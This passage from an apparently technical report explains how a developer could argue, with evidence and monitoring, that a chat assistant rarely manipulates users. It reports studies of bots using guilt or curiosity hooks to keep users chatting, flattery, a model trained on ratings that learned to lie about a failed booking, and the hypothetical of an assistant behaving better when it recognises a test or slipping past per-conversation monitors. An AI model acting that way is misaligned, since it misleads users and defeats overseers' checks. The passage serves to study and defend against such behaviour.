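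De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the bot instead said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages. Curiosity helped explain the difference, but enjoyment did not.

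In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated the imaginary company behind it. Replies that used physical restraint or begged the user to stay made people more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The "one more thing" reply had no detectable effect on either, although people found it more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that ran an A/B test on these replies would see the "one more thing" reply increase use with no apparent downside. It would probably keep that reply, and the staff involved might think of it only as the version that performed better.

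In records of real conversations with Flourish, 11.5% of the conversations included a goodbye. If the same were true of the example assistant, and it manipulated users in 13.5% of the conversations with a goodbye, the lowest rate among the five apps, its overall rate would be about 155 times the limit.

### Advertising and the pledges against it

Advertising in general-purpose chatbots went from an experiment to a substantial business during 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that began in February with US adults on the free and cheapest paid tiers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that ChatGPT had more than 100,000 advertisers by October. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that annualised ad revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, reached $3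 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on November 30. It had been $2 billion before the holiday season.

Before the test began, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers, that they would be labelled and separate, and that the company would put users' trust ahead of revenue. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." That promise matters most for manipulation, because longer conversations offer more chances to show advertisements.

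The design gives some support to the promise about answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that chooses advertisements runs separately from the one that writes replies, although it includes a language model that reads the conversation and selects candidate ads. This separation should make it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable answer. But a company could still train the reply model on signals that happen to raise advertising revenue, such as return visits, so the promise about time spent needs separate evidence.

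Payment by results strengthens the commercial pressure. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says most campaigns now use bidding based on clicks or outcomes. The company also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that users can talk to after clicking an advertisement. A rule that advertisements never affect answers barely applies to such an agent, because its answers are themselves advertising.

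Anthropic has so far ruled out advertising in Claude. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that Anthropic's stock market listing and heavy financial commitments could test that position. Refusing advertising removes one incentive to manipulate users, but a company that sells subscriptions still gains when users upgrade or decide not to cancel.

Developers sometimes act against their short-term interests. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update even though users in its tests had liked it, which is evidence that a company can put concerns about flattery ahead of users' approval. But OpenAI withdrew the update only after releasing it, and had released it because of that approval. Blocking a popular update before release, as OpenAI has since promised to do, would be stronger evidence.

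### Documents the case should contain

A general statement that the company puts users first would be of little help to a reviewer. The developer should supply documents that show what it rewards:

| Document | What it would show | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward used in training, with its weight and the date it was added | Which signals shape the model, and whether any depends on the user's mood or later behaviour | A thumbs-up reward added with nothing to counteract flattery |
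| Definitions of product metrics | What the company means by words such as "engagement" | Minutes spent after a goodbye count as success |
| Launch criteria | Which results can stop a release, and who decides | Staff record manipulation results but can ignore them |
| Logs of all experiments, including abandoned ones | What the company tried, what it kept and why | The versions it keeps use more pressure than those it rejects |
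| Rule separating advertising from answers | What information can pass between the two systems | Advertising clicks appear in the training data |
| Sources of revenue and staff targets | Who gains when users stay, click or upgrade | A manager's bonus depends on upgrades alone |

The GPT-4o episode suggests that such documents can be useful before a release. A list of rewards would have shown the new thumbs-up signal, and the launch criteria would have shown that no required test measured flattery. A reviewer with both would have known what to test, although neither would have proved that the update was sycophantic.

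Most of these documents describe what the company intends, and the experiment logs are the best record of what it did. The developer should include the logs in full, with the messages that users saw. It should also show that the teams have separate goals. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that regulators require independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between the teams that optimise advertisements and those that align the model. Outsiders can study some effects of advertising themselves. For example, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees advertisements on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. But outsiders cannot see the training rewards or abandoned experiments unless the developer gives them access, which the section on outside review discusses.

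### The example assistant's free tier

Suppose 8 million of the example assistant's 10 million daily conversations are on the free tier. The developer earns money from these conversations when users click on advertisements or upgrade.

The developer's list of rewards contains paid raters' judgements, an automated fact check, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The thumbs-up is the most obvious problem, so the developer removes it from training. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the developer still uses it, but only to choose conversations for raters to examine. It should not automatically penalise replies that get a thumbs-down. In Williams and colleagues' study, simulated users gave negative ratings when they were truthfully told that a booking had failed, and a model trained to avoid such ratings learned to lie.

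The launch criteria are a second problem. The developer releases an update if more users return within seven days and the safety tests show no new failures, so a user who returns because she feels guilty counts the same as one who returns for a good recipe. Adding a check on cancellations would not be enough, because the curiosity hook did not make people more inclined to leave. The developer instead has people compare conversations from the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and lets them block the release.

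The experiment logs reveal a third problem, which nobody had intended. Over six months, staff tested 40 wordings of the upgrade offer. Ten used some form of pressure, such as a countdown or a suggestion that the user would be letting herself down, and 30 did not:

| | Tested | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Without pressure | 30 | 4 | 13% |

If pressure had made no difference to which wordings the company kept, the chance that at least six of the ten winners would use it would have been less than 1%. Even if the staff looked only at sales, they selected for pressure. The developer withdraws the six offers and has a reader check every new wording against the definition of manipulation before any user sees it.

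Finally, the developer writes its rule on advertising. The model that writes replies receives no information about which companies are advertising, and its training data excludes clicks and purchases. Sponsored suggestions appear outside the answer and are clearly labeled, and the system that selects them cannot use signs of distress from current or past conversations. Otherwise, a user who mentioned her debts on Monday might see an advertisement for an expensive loan while asking about dinner on Friday. The developer can test part of the rule by repeating the earlier mattress experiment with and without a sponsor. If it later introduced sponsored agents, the safety case would have to cover everything those agents wrote, because users would encounter them inside the product.

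Some rewards for manipulation remain after these changes. The developer still wants users to return and upgrade, and return visits still count in favour of an update. Claim 3 should list those two incentives and the checks that counteract them, so that a reviewer can ask whether the checks have ever blocked anything.

### Whether incentives prove anything about behaviour

A critic could reply that none of these documents shows what the assistant does. A salesperson may be honest or dishonest whether paid by commission or salary. Chai's advertising did not make it the most manipulative companion app, and a model with no commercial incentive may have learned to use guilt and flattery from human writing. The critic might add that the developer's bonus scheme is irrelevant if the developer has already tested tens of thousands of conversations.

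The critic is right that incentives cannot establish the current rate of manipulation, and the developer should not use good documents to excuse a bad test result. But every test leaves some doubt, and what a reviewer should conclude from it depends partly on how plausible manipulation was beforehand. In the earlier probe example, a reviewer who started with a 20% suspicion was left with 4.8% after the probe raised no alarm. One who started at 5% would be left with about 1%. The documents give reviewers a reason to start higher or lower. For example, they should start higher if the developer trained the assistant on thumbs-up ratings and return visits.

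Incentives are even more useful for predicting change. Suppose the example assistant now manipulates users in 1 of every 20,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, and the developer updates it at the end of each month. If each update raises the rate by 30%, the average over six months will be about 1.06 in 10,000, and the top claim will be false.

Tests of single updates would probably miss such a slow rise. In a sample of 195,000 conversations, even a perfect judge would find on average about 10 manipulative ones before the first update and 13 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If records showed that the developer chose each update because it brought users back more often, that would be a good reason to suspect that the increase was real. The developer could then test a larger sample, or have the safety case expire after two months instead of six.

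## Monitoring conversations after release

The developer's tests and records show how the example assistant behaved when they were collected, but the top claim covers the next six months. In that time, new kinds of users will arrive, staff will rewrite the instructions and upgrade offers, and the developer will probably replace the model. Where outside businesses build on a model, any of them can change their instructions overnight. Some effects, such as growing dependence on the assistant, may take weeks or months to develop. The fourth claim, that monitoring would catch a rise in manipulation and trigger action, therefore needs evidence from live use.

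A monitoring scheme for the assistant would have five parts:

- Traffic analysis groups similar conversations, so that staff can notice patterns nobody thought to test for.
- A model judge labels a random sample every day, and people read what it flags.
- A complaint channel takes reports from users and from relatives who notice a change in them.
- Follow-up surveys ask the same users, months apart, about their spending, their friendships and their reliance on the assistant.
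- Randomised comparisons give different groups of volunteers different versions of the product for several weeks.

### Finding patterns in traffic

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built Clio, an early traffic analysis tool, at Anthropic. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and another model removes any description that still reveals something private. Analysts see only the remaining descriptions. On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the subject categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the example assistant's developer could analyse a day's 10 million conversations for about $4,900.

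Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that are not visible in a single transcript. Clio, for example, detected many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked acceptable, but together they showed a coordinated spam operation. The same method might show the example assistant's developer that thousands of users who mention cancelling get a reply about how well the assistant knows them.

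Traffic analysis can also show which kinds of conversation a judge misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups with high scores in which Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged few conversations. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of one group, which consisted of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The example assistant's developer could use such disagreements to choose conversations for people to read. But Clio is unsuited to finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a pattern is absent, so the developer still needs a daily count to support a figure of 1 in 10,000.

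### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to look for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential". Their sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as routine programming, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for three kinds of distortion:

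- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms a user's delusion or invents information.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by letting it decide whether her partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user lets the assistant make personal decisions, or sends the messages it writes to a romantic interest word for word.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

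| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment to the assistant appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to it in 1 in 3,900. Distortion was generally more common where these conditions were more severe.

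A reviewer can't compare these rates directly with the example assistant's limit, because much of what the study counted is not manipulation. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and Anthropic says they gave up their own judgement and Claude went along with it. But the most common form of reality distortion was flattering agreement, which is manipulation under the example case's definition when someone relies on it for a decision. If more than about one in eight of the severe reality-distortion conversations met that definition, their rate alone would exceed 1 in 10,000.

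The severe rates are also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level can turn a moderate conversation into a severe one. If the model made that mistake with one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion, the mistakes would account for roughly half of the severe total. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

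Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had typically sent a message the assistant wrote and regretted it. For a product the size of the example assistant, 0.018% would be about 1,800 conversations a day. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the assistant.

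To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise was gradual and roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. Sensitive subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or only in which users leave ratings. The example assistant's developer could test whether a new model was the cause by keeping a small random group of users on the old version. If the rate rose equally in both groups, the new model would not be the cause.

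Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. Approval was below average when users seemed to have acted on the assistant's judgements or scripts, and they often regretted doing so. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief kept rating the conversations favourably, presumably because they still believed it.

The study's biggest gap is that it examined each conversation separately, so it could not track a user from week to week or show what happened after the chat ended.

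### Effects that take weeks to appear

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, surveyed 4,076 users, and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of the heavy users rarely or never showed any given emotional sign, such as affection for the chatbot. An average over all users would hide the small number who showed such signs in more than half of their conversations and the minority who showed them more often over time.

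The same researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, on personal or other subjects, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The 981 who finished were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised less. Those who used it most reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the five-minute minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the trial's full report, covers more than 300,000 messages.

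A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), compared randomly assigned groups, which makes it stronger evidence of cause. Among participants assigned personal conversations, the share who would choose an AI for talking about personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned impersonal conversations, the share who would choose an AI hardly changed. These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whom participants later confided in. The change might even be an improvement for someone with no one to talk to.

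Short tests can favour a version of a product that looks worse after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to make five versions of an older model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the study their desire for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. A separate group who talked to the model only once showed no detectable effect of this kind a month later.

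The warmer versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more would come to want the AI more while liking it less. That estimate depends on classifying each person from four weeks of ratings, so it is less certain than the averages. Still, a company that ran a one-day test would probably have released a warmer version.

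*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with flattery. Its three-week trial assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Those with the agreeable AI felt better understood by it, but rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, but a chatbot with millions of users could affect many people this way.

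Studies lasting a year can lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached only 439 of them about a year later. Companionship use predicted lower well-being, but the people who dropped out may have differed from those who answered, so the researchers corrected for this statistically. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) instead returned to people from an earlier five-week experiment, which gave the researchers a year-old record of each person's motives for using AI.

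The example assistant's developer could test each major update by giving volunteers either the old or the new version for a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on social satisfaction as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found, the developer would need about 390 people in each group at the end of the month. If only 37% stayed to the end, as in the Character.AI study, each group would have to start with about 1,060. Successive versions of a product usually differ less than an agreeable and a neutral AI do, and detecting an effect a quarter as large would take 16 times as many people. Phang and colleagues think users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which would rule out enrolling all users automatically.

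The surveys should cover more than mood, because a user might be cheerful while losing the habit of checking what the assistant says. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) divides long-term risks into social and emotional, cognitive, epistemic (affecting what people believe) and clinical ones.

### An alarm for the example assistant

Suppose the developer samples 100,000 conversations a day, 1% of the total, and the assistant is exactly at the limit of 1 manipulative conversation in 10,000. The daily sample will contain 10 manipulative conversations on average, but chance will move the count between about 4 and 17 on nearly all days. If the judge were perfect, an alarm set to go off at 19 or more would give a false alarm about once every 140 days. If an update doubled the rate to 2 in 10,000, the alarm would catch it on any given day about 62% of the time and miss it three days in a row only about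 6% of the time.

Real judges make mistakes. With the sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 99.9% assumed earlier, the expected daily numbers are:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations in the sample | 10 | 20 |
| Manipulative conversations flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total flags | 108 | 116 |

The doubling adds only 8 flags to a total that typically varies by about 10 from one day to the next. If nobody checked the flags, the developer would have to add them up for about 13 days to get the same 0.7% risk of a false alarm and 62% chance of catching the change. In those 13 days the assistant would manipulate users in about 26,000 conversations, twice as many as in the same length of time before the update. Even the 13-day estimate assumes that the judge's accuracy stays constant. If its specificity fell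 from 99.9% to 99.89%, perhaps because a new school year brought more essays about propaganda, that alone would add 10 flags a day.

Having people read the flags, about 110 a day, removes most of this delay. They would confirm an average of 8 cases a day before the update and 16 after it. An alarm set at 16 would go off falsely on about 0.8% of days before the update and catch the doubling on 53% of days after it.

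A daily alarm is less useful for detecting slow change. In the earlier example of drift, a rate of 1 in 20,000 rose by 30% with each monthly update. An alarm based on a 28-day total of the daily samples would catch the first rise about 70% of the time, provided the developer already knew the original rate well. The developer should therefore run both the daily and the 28-day alarms.

Conversations with people in acute distress again need a separate, larger sample. If only 1% of traffic is sampled, a rise in manipulation from 1 to 2 in 10,000 of these conversations would add only one case to the counts every ten days.

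### What happens after an alarm

Claim 4 depends on a response that the developer has fixed in advance. For the example assistant, the rules could be:

1. A named person outside the product and sales teams owns the alarm and can stop releases without asking anyone.
2. On the day of an alarm, the owner pauses all updates and draws another 300,000 conversations. People read everything the judge flags, probably 320 to 350 conversations.
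3. If they confirm 36 or more cases, the owner restores the previous version within 24 hours. An unchanged assistant at the limit would reach 36 only about 1% of the time, and one with a doubled rate would do so about 97% of the time.
4. The developer suspends the safety case for the faulty version and tells everyone who relies on it. It can cite the case again only after it has found the cause and repeated the tests that missed the problem.

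Restoring the old version won't help if the problem has another cause, such as the arrival of many younger users. The owner therefore also needs the power to switch off features like upgrade offers inside conversations. The developer must keep the old version ready to run. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o.

If the alarm has never gone off, the assistant may be behaving well or the alarm may not work. The developer can test the alarm with monthly drills. Someone adds 10 invented manipulative conversations to the daily sample without telling the readers, then records whether the alarm goes off and how long the owner takes to act. A record of twelve drills would support the fourth claim far better than a description of the procedure.

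### Updating the case as evidence arrives

Monitoring produces new evidence every day, and a safety case that exists only as a long document will soon be out of date. Engineers use the term "living safety case" for one that changes with the evidence. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes storing each result as a record that software can read. For the example assistant, one record might contain:

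| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Rate of manipulative conversations |
| Description | How often the assistant manipulates its users in live use |
| Metric | Confirmed cases in the daily samples, adjusted for those the judge misses |
| Value | 0.6 per 10,000 |
| Evidence | A digital fingerprint of the exact model, and a link to the readers' labels |
| Context | October; all languages; memory on; both tiers |

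Each record links to the claims that depend on it. If the developer replaces the model, the fingerprint no longer matches and the record stops supporting claim 1. The release software can then block the new version until someone supplies new results. Zhao built a prototype that blocks releases that break a safety policy set in advance.

Automated checks work well for expired results and missed thresholds, but they cannot determine whether the argument is still sound. If the assistant learned a tactic missing from the judge's list, the recorded rate might stay at 0.6 while the true rate rose. People therefore have to revise the argument when traffic analysis or a complaint reveals something new. Constant updating also makes it easy to weaken a case gradually, for instance by narrowing the definition of manipulation in a month when the count is high. The developer should keep every old version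 and require outside approval for any change to the definition, the limit or the alarm.

### What monitoring can miss

The most serious objection is that checks on single conversations can miss harm that builds up over many innocent-looking chats. An assistant that remarks every week on how unsupportive a user's sister is, for example, might pass every daily check. Anthropic acknowledges that its own safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss such patterns. The developer can respond by sampling users as well as conversations. If the assistant were isolating 1 in 1,000 users, reading the six-month histories of 3,000 randomly chosen users would give a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Few users would agree to have their histories read, and those who did might not be typical. A model could read the histories first and pass on only the suspicious ones, but it would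 have to recognise the pattern, so the problem is only partly solved.

Some users like being manipulated, or at least like the results. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Users' preferences can reasonably justify a friendly tone, which they can see and choose, but not false praise for a business plan, because a user who wants encouragement has not agreed to be misled about his prospects. The developer should therefore not let user approval affect which conversations it counts as manipulative. It could also ask consenting users about flagged advice a month later, once they have seen how it turned out, though those who still hold a false belief will probably still approve.

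The developer cannot see every conversation. Tamkin and colleagues left business customers out of their published results and could not analyse conversations from some organisations whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. A developer that cannot monitor some deployments should either exclude them from its claim or require the businesses to run the judge themselves and report the counts.

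The example assistant might offer a private mode that stores nothing, and people may choose it for their most sensitive problems. If 5% of conversations were private and the assistant manipulated users in 20 of every 10,000 of them, those conversations alone would reach the limit of 1 in 10,000 for all conversations. The developer could run the judge during each private chat and keep only a daily total of flags. That total would be about 1,300 at this rate, compared with 540 if private chats were at the ordinary limit, so a problem this large would be obvious. A small rise would be harder to interpret, because nobody could check the flags without the conversations.

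Closer monitoring also reduces users' privacy. With 110 flags a day, the readers would go through about 40,000 private conversations a year, more than 90% of which would contain no manipulation. Summaries protect privacy better than transcripts, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows that an attacker can still extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Anthropic also switches off some of Clio's privacy protections for safety investigations, so that a few authorised staff can trace misuse to an account.

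The example assistant's developer should tell users that people may read flagged conversations, remove names before anyone reads them, and delete the text once reviewers have judged them. It also needs to protect the labels, because a system that looks for frightened and lonely users creates a list of them, which would be valuable to anyone selling loans or subscriptions. The rule that keeps signs of distress away from the advertising system must therefore cover the monitoring data too.

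## Recording doubts and stating confidence

The 95% in the example assistant's top claim covers only sampling error, not doubts such as whether the assistant behaves better when it is being tested. Whoever approves the release needs to know how sure the developer is given such doubts. The developer therefore has to write its doubts down, settle as many as it can and judge how confident it can be despite the rest.

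### Assurance 2.0

One of the best-developed methods for recording doubts and stating confidence is Assurance 2.0, which the software safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It requires "indefeasible" confidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that a safety case's writers need not remove every doubt, but must answer the credible ones thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) takes the idea from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, because nobody can be certain that a system is safe.

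The authors begin with a positive account, in which the claims at each step must together guarantee the claim above them. If they don't, the authors add a "side-claim" to fill the gap. The example assistant's four sub-claims need at least one side-claim, that no important kind of manipulation is both too subtle for the list of cues to catch and too rare for the experiments to detect. Writing this assumption down lets a reviewer challenge it.

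Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what a piece of evidence measures from the claim it is meant to support. Their example is American bombers in the Second World War, which came back with fewer bullet holes in their engines than elsewhere. The holes showed where a plane could be hit and still return, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were fewest. Complaints about the example assistant are a similarly skewed sample, because they come only from users who noticed something wrong.

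Authors can weigh a piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. An assistant that manipulates users at half the permitted rate is about 16 times as likely to pass the larger behaviour test described earlier as one that manipulates them at the permitted rate. Users' approval is much weaker evidence. In the earlier experiment on financial advice, people were only 1.12 times as likely to call the neutral adviser helpful as one with a hidden goal.

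The next step is to search for defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the team that wrote the safety case attack its own argument first, followed by colleagues from elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. The team must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a residual doubt.

Doubts that are trivial alone may matter when there are many of them. Suppose the developer has barely tested the assistant in a language that accounts for 0.1% of conversations. Even if the assistant manipulated users in 25 of every 10,000 conversations in that language, those cases would use up only 2.5% of a permitted total of 1 in every 10,000 conversations overall. Forty such languages would use up all of it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) therefore recommends counting minor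 doubts and limiting their combined risk.

### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes eliminative argumentation as refuting a negative claim, such as "the system is unsafe", instead of confirming a positive one. The example assistant's developer would list every reason it can think of that the assistant might manipulate people, then try to rule each one out.

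One way to report progress is a "Baconian probability", which *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains as the number of resolved defeaters written alongside the total. A case that has resolved 9 of 12 defeaters scores 9|12. This does not mean the case has a 75% chance of being right, because the method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds, and the three that remain may include the only serious one. The score also falls to 9|15 if a diligent reviewer finds three more defeaters, so the developer has a reason not to invite thorough review.

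Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on whether the earlier figure already allowed for the doubt. If a reviewer was 80% sure of the claim after allowing for the possibility that the assistant recognises tests, ruling that out should take her above 80%. If she had never thought of it, her 80% was too high, and removing the doubt may only bring her back to 80%.

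### Keeping a record of defeaters

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers to find out what records of defeaters usually lack. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard card for recording the challenged part of the argument, the reason for the doubt, its severity, who raised it, when and where it applies, the response, any remaining risk and the current status.

Their example concerns a drone that has to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors made detection more reliable, but in glare the sensors could disagree, and the drone would switch between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card lists the severity as moderate to high, because evasive manoeuvres came too late in two of eight test flights. The response is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but some drone models cannot do this, so the card lists a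 remaining risk and its status stays "open".

The example assistant's developer might record these five defeaters, one for each kind of evidence. The results are invented.

| Evidence | Doubt | What it attacks | Severity | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Paid volunteers may resist influence better than users in distress | The step from the experiment to claim 2 | High for users in crisis, moderate overall | A trial of a gentler version with 1,000 distressed users found no difference, but could have missed one of up to 7 points | Residual |
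| Behaviour tests | The assistant may behave better when it recognises a test | The results that support claim 1 | Critical | Compare them with conversations from a limited early release | Open |
| Model internals | The probe may miss tendencies that nobody planted | The step from "no alarm" to "no tendency to manipulate" | Moderate, because claim 1 has other support | The probe caught only 8 of 20 copies that had learned to manipulate by themselves, so the case gives it less weight | Residual |
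| Incentives | Return visits still count in favour of an update | Claim 3 | High, because small monthly rises add up | Readers who don't know which version is new can block it | Mitigated |
| Live monitoring | Pressure may build up over many innocent-looking chats | Claim 4 | High | Read the histories of 3,000 users, although those who consent may not be typical | Open |

The third entry shows why a record should include disappointing results. A result of 8 out of 20 leaves the reviewer in the earlier probe example with a suspicion of 13% instead of about 5%.

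Each entry also needs a condition for reopening it, such as a new model or a change to memory. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The paper builds on a Google DeepMind safety case, which outsiders have since reviewed (see the next section). It challenges the company's claim about taking the agent out of service on three points of timing: the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capabilities while the claim is in force, and code already inside products sold to customers. Similarly, restoring an old version of the example assistant does nothing for a user who has already left her partner on the assistant's advice.

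The same paper asks the decision-maker to write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. This would be useful in the case of the example assistant, whose release might depend on a manager who has never seen how the probe works.

Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers choose or misclassify doubts so that a safety case looks stronger than it is. For example, a developer could fill 50 cards with spelling mistakes in the test scenarios and never mention that the assistant recognises when it is being tested. Reviewers should therefore look for missing doubts before considering how many the developer has resolved.

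### Combining the four sub-claims

Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims. If the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

In the worst case the doubts never overlap, so they add up to 4 × 5% = 20% and the chance is 80%. The developer can therefore say "at least 80%" without arguing that the doubts are independent.

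That figure leaves out the side-claim. If the developer is 90% sure that the list of cues and the experiments together cover every important kind of manipulation, the combined figure falls to 73%, or 70% in the worst case. To reach 95% overall, the developer would have to be about 99% sure of each sub-claim and of the side-claim.

Multiplication can also be too pessimistic, because it gives the chance that every sub-claim is true, and the top claim might survive the failure of one. Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending it as a general rule in their 2025 report, partly for this reason. For example, if the company's incentives began to push the assistant towards manipulation, monitoring might still catch the change in time. Suppose the top claim would survive the failure of either claim 3 or claim 4, but not both, and that the two fail independently. The chance that both fail is 0.05 ×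 0.05, or 0.25%, and overall confidence before the side-claim rises from 81% to 90%. But a company desperate for revenue might both reward manipulative sales and ignore the alarms they trigger. The developer should use the lower figure unless it can show that the same pressure would not defeat both protections.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of how doubt about combining two methods can lower confidence in a claim. If one method leaves 5% doubt and an independent one leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5%. But if the people writing the safety case are only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough and sufficient for the claim, the combined confidence is 89.5%, lower than the 95% from the first method alone. This result should prompt them to examine how the two methods could fail together.

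### Tests that fail together

The same problem arises when two tests support one sub-claim. Suppose each test wrongly passes a manipulative assistant 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will do so 1% of the time. If half of each test's errors instead have a common cause, such as the assistant recognising that it is being tested, that cause alone will make both tests wrongly pass the assistant 5% of the time. Separate errors bring the total to about 5.3%.

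The difference is large for a reviewer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the assistant exceeds the limit. The table is calculated on the assumption that both tests always pass an acceptable assistant.

| Evidence | Chance that a manipulative assistant passes | Suspicion that remains |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 10% | 2.4% |
| Two independent tests | 1% | 0.25% |
| Two tests that share half their errors | 5.3% | 1.3% |

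The second test reduces the suspicion about tenfold if its errors are independent of the first test's, but only by about half if they are not. Writing another thousand scenarios for the same kind of test would probably help even less. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that people would not already expect from the first result. For the example assistant, a count from live conversations would be better than a second artificial test, because users in those conversations are not testing the assistant.

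### A probability for a cyber safety case

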